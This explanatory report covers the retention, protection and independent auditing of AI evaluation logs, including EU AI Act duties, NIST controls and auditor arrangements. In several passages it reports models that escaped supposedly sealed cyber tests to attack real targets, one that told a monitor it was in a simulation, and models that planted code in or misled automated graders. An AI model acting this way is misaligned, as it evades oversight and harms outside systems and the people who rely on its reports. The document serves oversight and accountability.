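Redaction can destroy links between cases. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations partly by comparing stolen credentials, which a redacted log would not have contained. Replacing each credential with a hash would keep the link without exposing the credential, as long as it is a long random password that nobody can guess. Hashing protects names and email addresses much less well, because a thief can hash a list of likely ones and look for a match. For those, the operator should use a hash that also depends on a secret key, and share the key only with an investigator who needs to compare records.

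Removing someone's personal data from a record breaks the log's hash chain. Operators can avoid this by encrypting each record with its own key and building the chain from the encrypted text. Deleting a key then makes its record unreadable, but the chain still verifies. An employee could also delete a key to destroy evidence, so no single person should be able to delete one.

Tiered rights work best when the least dangerous tier is useful by itself. Times, run numbers, tool names and network addresses reveal little about how to carry out an attack, and they are enough for many searches. For example, when Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July, it used AI agents to pick out the runs that might have had internet access, and the agents missed some. One of the missed runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real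 target. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. If the network layer had recorded whether each run had a connection, a simple query could have produced the full list of connected runs.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the software flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A team could run the initial scan without anyone reading the text, and give reviewers access only to the roughly 2% it flagged. But if every transcript had needed separate approval to decrypt, a search of this size would have been impractical. Operators therefore need an emergency procedure for opening many records quickly, which should require approval from at least two people and log what they open.

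Log text can also be dangerous to the software that reads it. OpenAI found that models sometimes planted malicious code in the machine that scored them, or printed text meant to mislead an automated grader. An AI model that reviews transcripts may encounter the same kind of text, so it should have no network access and only the tools it needs to read and report.

It is still unclear how much protection a log can have before it becomes useless as evidence. Nian and colleagues list redaction, encryption and controlled disclosure as promising, but say their work does not establish which of these methods keep enough detail for an audit.

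### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

Both companies announced changes in August. OpenAI's report lists its changes under the heading "Changes made", although much of the work was unfinished. The table separates the changes each company described as done or in force from those it described as under way.

| | Done or in force | Under way or planned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, isolation | No package server in the research containers; virtual machines compulsory for high-risk code; no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk runs | Tighter limits on outbound traffic across research clusters; isolation or replacement of other shared services |
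| OpenAI, monitoring | Monitoring of models' reasoning in training and evaluation of frontier models | The same for every run with tools; more sensors on individual machines |
| OpenAI, stopping | Round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts; the 30-minute pause rule | Tools to halt all runs of one type; automatic shutdown if nobody answers a page |
| Anthropic, isolation | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber tests | Repair of faulty settings found in other test environments |
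| Anthropic, live checks | A classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person | An updated version for some training environments, which remain paused |
| Anthropic, access | New rules for outside testers | Controls to keep staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards |

Some of OpenAI's entries in the middle column are based on statements that a control "is required", so some machines may not have it yet. In another August post, OpenAI says it paused frontier models' runs with code execution or internet tools immediately after the incident, then decided case by case which could resume. OpenAI also says it now monitors every use of its Astra model as an agent, including in evaluations, and was pausing internal work that did not yet meet its stricter requirements. These controls need to be strong, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra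 as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The unfinished items on stopping runs are especially important. An automatic shutdown when nobody responds would cover a missed page, but not a wrong decision like the one in June to let the run continue. The 30-minute rule addresses wrong decisions of that kind by making a pause the default.

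Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Its rules for outside testers add several more layers. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and with no internet connection, and check that the assigned task is solvable. The prompt should tell the model not to use the internet instead of saying that there is no connection, a claim that was false in all four incidents. A live monitor given the permitted scope should end any run that exceeds it. Anthropic has resumed outside cyber tests under these rules and says it follows them internally.

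Anthropic has also tested its monitors on the known incidents, and the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. These tests were done in hindsight, but they suggest that a live check should not depend on the model's account of where it is. A check that only compares each connection with a list of permitted addresses is unaffected by that account.

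## Who must keep evaluation logs and who may examine them

A log makes an organisation accountable only if someone independent can obtain it, understand it and impose a consequence. In the incidents described above, at least one of these conditions was usually missing. When Anthropic searched its contractors' conversations, the people who read the suspicious ones worked for the company whose controls had failed. OpenAI's outside investigators were more independent, but they relied on OpenAI for data and could not penalise anyone.

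A law can create these conditions by requiring organisations to keep records and empowering an authority to demand them. The European Union's AI Act does both, but its rules on logs were written with other kinds of AI system in mind.

### The AI Act's rules on logs

The Act's logging rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which are those covered by certain product safety laws (listed in Annex I) or used for sensitive purposes such as remote biometric identification (listed in Annex III). The provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use, and the deployer is the one that uses it. The table is based on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which prints the amended Act.

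| Article | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | The provider keeps technical documentation available to authorities | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 21 | The provider gives an authority access to logs under its control, on a reasoned request | Not specified |
| 26 | The deployer keeps logs under its control | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

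None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for systems listed by purpose and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety laws. It cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for changing the dates. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

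Article 26 requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An operator that deleted its logs after exactly six months would have lost the evidence in two of the cases at Anthropic. The company found the January 2026 attack by Claude Opus 4.6 in August, and it reviewed some contractor conversations up to eleven months after they took place.

Article 12 requires logs to help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. It lists compulsory fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It does not mention candidate prompts, judges or selection decisions.

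*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a full technical log is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or how they exercised oversight. OpenAI's alert of 27 June fits this description. An investigator could not tell from a record of the agents' scanning why the evaluation continued, and would also need to know who considered stopping it, what they knew and who had the authority to decide.

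### Whether these rules reach internal evaluations

A developer's internal evaluation system will probably fall outside the logging rules because testing a model for dangerous abilities is not one of the purposes that make a system high-risk. The Act also excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service.

This exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". It is unclear whether that phrase includes a supposedly sealed test that accidentally reaches the internet, as tests at Anthropic did. The Act describes a real-world testing plan as a document setting out the test's objectives, methods, location, population and duration, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of planned trials.

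The exclusion also ends when a system enters service, which can happen without a public release. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo (2025), writing for the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a company can therefore come under the Act by using its own unreleased system in Europe. If he is right, it matters whether a developer was only testing a model or already using it for its own work.

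A second exemption covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads it narrowly. Recital 25, an introductory passage of the Act, keeps other AI systems under the Act even when people use them for research, and treats product-oriented research separately.

Since the Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes improving a production process, even at full scale. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate fault so that researchers can study it would probably count as scientific research, but improving a commercial model's abilities would not.

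Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Scale is a poor test of whether work is scientific, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and makes no product. The exemption also refers to "AI systems or AI models", so it is unclear how it applies to a research system that a company builds around a general-purpose model. Many evaluation systems are built this way, with a commercial model as the judge. The company might argue that the system is exempt even though the judge is not. But an evaluation that helps decide whether to release a product looks more like product research than science.

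Even if a court rejected both exemptions, Articles 12 and 26 would apply only to a high-risk evaluation system. The exemptions therefore matter more for the Act's other duties than for its logging rules.

Article 18 requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, including test logs and signed test reports. A company selling a face-recognition system, for example, would need to keep records of how it tested the product. This duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover the evaluation of a general-purpose model that isn't part of one.

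### General-purpose models and internal use

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind that most dangerous-capability evaluations test. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce it. The Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, describes how they can meet these duties. Pistillo quotes several of its measures:

- Signatories assess risks along the model's whole lifecycle, including development before release.
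- They continue to develop, release or use the model only if they find the risks acceptable.
- They report how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.
- They describe in general terms the techniques they plan to use to develop the model over the next six months.

A company can't do the first two without evaluation results, so the Code gives it a strong reason to keep records from before release. But a description in a report contains much less than an audit log. If a company reported that a model failed a bioweapons test in 3% of attempts, a reviewer would still need the log to check the figure.

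It is also uncertain whether these duties cover a model that never leaves the company. The Act applies to general-purpose models when a provider places them on the market, but it does not mention putting them into service, as it does for AI systems. Pistillo argues that a model usually becomes part of a system before anyone uses it, and that the system can be in service. He adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be strange, because the Act would then cover weaker internal systems but not the most capable ones. This is a good argument about the Act's purpose, but the lack of any mention of service for models is still an obstacle, and Pistillo himself calls the question open.

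California's Senate Bill 53 is clearer on this point. Pistillo notes that it requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer therefore can't avoid the duty by keeping a model in-house. But the provision doesn't specify which prompts, scores or selection decisions the developer has to keep.

### NIST's controls

More detailed rules for logs come from computer security. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of controls for protecting information systems. The table applies four of them to an evaluation system.

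| Control | What it asks for | In an evaluation system |
|---|---|---|
| AU-3, content of audit records | What happened, when, where, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved | Run 41 sent prompt P2 from Ortiz's account at 10:14, and the judge scored the response |
| AU-6, review and reporting | Regular review of records for unusual activity, with findings reported to named people or roles | A reviewer checks each week for runs without approval and reports them to the head of security |
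| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protection of records and logging tools against unauthorised access, changes and deletion | The agent and its operator cannot edit the log |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Division of sensitive tasks between people | Whoever grants access to dangerous models does not also manage the log |

A log could satisfy AU-3 and still be useless for rescoring, so an evaluation team has to add the fields its own work needs.

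AU-6 and AC-5 come closer to accountability because they assign responsibilities to people. AU-6 requires reviewers to report their findings to designated people or roles, since a finding with no recipient can go unaddressed. AC-5 requires duties to be separated, but the people who hold them can all work for the same company. If the same manager supervises the person who approves a test and the person who reviews its log, that manager may still be able to suppress the result.

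US federal agencies and the contractors who run systems for them must apply controls from the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue to federal information systems. Agencies start from a set of controls that depends on how much harm a failure could do, and the lowest set leaves out AC-5, the control on separation of duties. Most private developers can treat the catalogue as advice unless a contract or another law makes it compulsory. A log that these rules cover on a federal agency's computer could therefore be exempt from them on a company's own.

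### Four kinds of reviewer

Who reads the log affects how much an outsider can trust the result. The table compares typical arrangements. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company temporarily.

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Power to publish | Consequence they can impose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Potentially everything | Weak, since managers control jobs and budgets | Needs the company's permission | Recommends a halt or discipline |
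| Contracted auditor | Set by contract | Depends on who selects and pays the auditor | Set by contract | Refuses a favourable opinion |
| Embedded evaluator | Potentially wide, within agreed terms | Depends on who can end the arrangement | Set by agreement | Warns managers, or the public if the terms allow |
| Regulator | What the law allows it to demand | Strong towards the company, less so towards the government | Set by law | Fines or orders, where the law provides them |

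Internal reviewers are the natural choice for urgent work because they know the system best and can start immediately. They are less reliable when a finding would embarrass the people they report to. External reviewers are freer to criticise, but the company may choose which records to give them so that it looks good.

Suppose 100 of a company's 2,000 evaluation runs had no approval. An auditor who picks 60 runs at random has about a 95% chance ($1 - 0.95^{60}$) of finding at least one. If the company picks the 60, the chance could be zero. The contract should therefore let the auditor draw the sample, from a list of runs that the auditor has checked against independent records.

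In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They propose an auditing system with four levels of assurance. The first represents the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. The second requires more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the third and fourth levels infeasible for now. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

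Auditors would examine models, see governance records and interview staff. This matters for evaluation logs because an approval or a decision to ignore an alert may exist only in a message or someone's memory. The audit would also cover models used only inside the company. Its conclusions would lapse when their main assumptions stopped being true, and a serious incident could trigger a new review.

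To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods when moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. A separate "auditor of auditors" would oversee them and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so their employers could gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to take oversight of auditors seriously, though it doesn't undermine the case for outside review.

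No company has to follow this proposal, whereas a regulator's powers don't depend on the company's consent. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can impose fines for the AI systems it supervises directly. It must publish its enforcement decisions, including the parties' names and any penalties. The European Union regulation gives the office five years from an infringement to use these powers, or five years from the end of a continuing infringement. Logs that a deployer keeps for only six months could therefore disappear long before that period ends.

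A regulator with the legal power to demand logs may still be unable to understand them. A folder of 100,000 transcripts is of little use to a regulator whose staff can't read attack code or check an AI reviewer's summary. The regulator could hire technical auditors to examine the logs while keeping its own power to demand records and impose penalties.

### Privacy, trade secrets and dangerous material

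Keeping evaluation logs for longer can conflict with privacy, because they may name testers, contractors and people whose data an agent opened by mistake. The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, and its six-month minimum does not apply where that law provides otherwise. An operator can often keep the useful part of the record by setting different retention periods for different fields. It might delete a stranger's address within days, keep the prompt and score for ten years, and replace the tester's name with a code that only a separate office can reverse.

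Companies also have good reasons to protect trade secrets. A log can reveal unreleased abilities, hidden instructions or methods that competitors would copy. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. They suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site, publishing a redacted report, and giving the full report to directors, executives and sometimes regulators.

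Who decides what counts as a secret is a harder question. If a company can remove any non-public information from a report, it can also remove information that is merely embarrassing. OpenAI's outside investigators could at least state whether they thought OpenAI had removed anything important. In AI Office proceedings, a company can ask for protection of its business secrets, but the office may still disclose information needed to prove an infringement.

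Auditors can usually examine logs without copying or publishing the text, by starting with the less dangerous fields and reading selected responses on a machine that stays with the company. This matters because the strongest objection to giving auditors access is that logs can contain dangerous material. A leak can't be undone, and every extra copy of a log could be stolen, but these are reasons to avoid copying and publishing the text rather than to refuse an audit.

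In some tests, the outputs may be illegal to possess. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act will prohibit certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the new regulation's introduction, the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance, where national law recognises a defence for such work. A defence for the tester may not cover an auditor who receives the log, or an operator who keeps it for years. Teams that run these tests need legal advice on storage and access before they generate anything, because keeping every output, as is usually advised, could break the law.

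<!-- Note for the editor: Article 19 is left out because the researcher's note on S2 asks for your clearance before it is used. The pages did not cover New York or Illinois law, California's rules on records, incident reports and audits, or the Code of Practice's own text, so these are missing or second-hand. The NIST SP 800-53 passage and the sentence on test logs in technical documentation come from general knowledge and need checking. The Singapore Consensus is not named because its page is marked background only. -->
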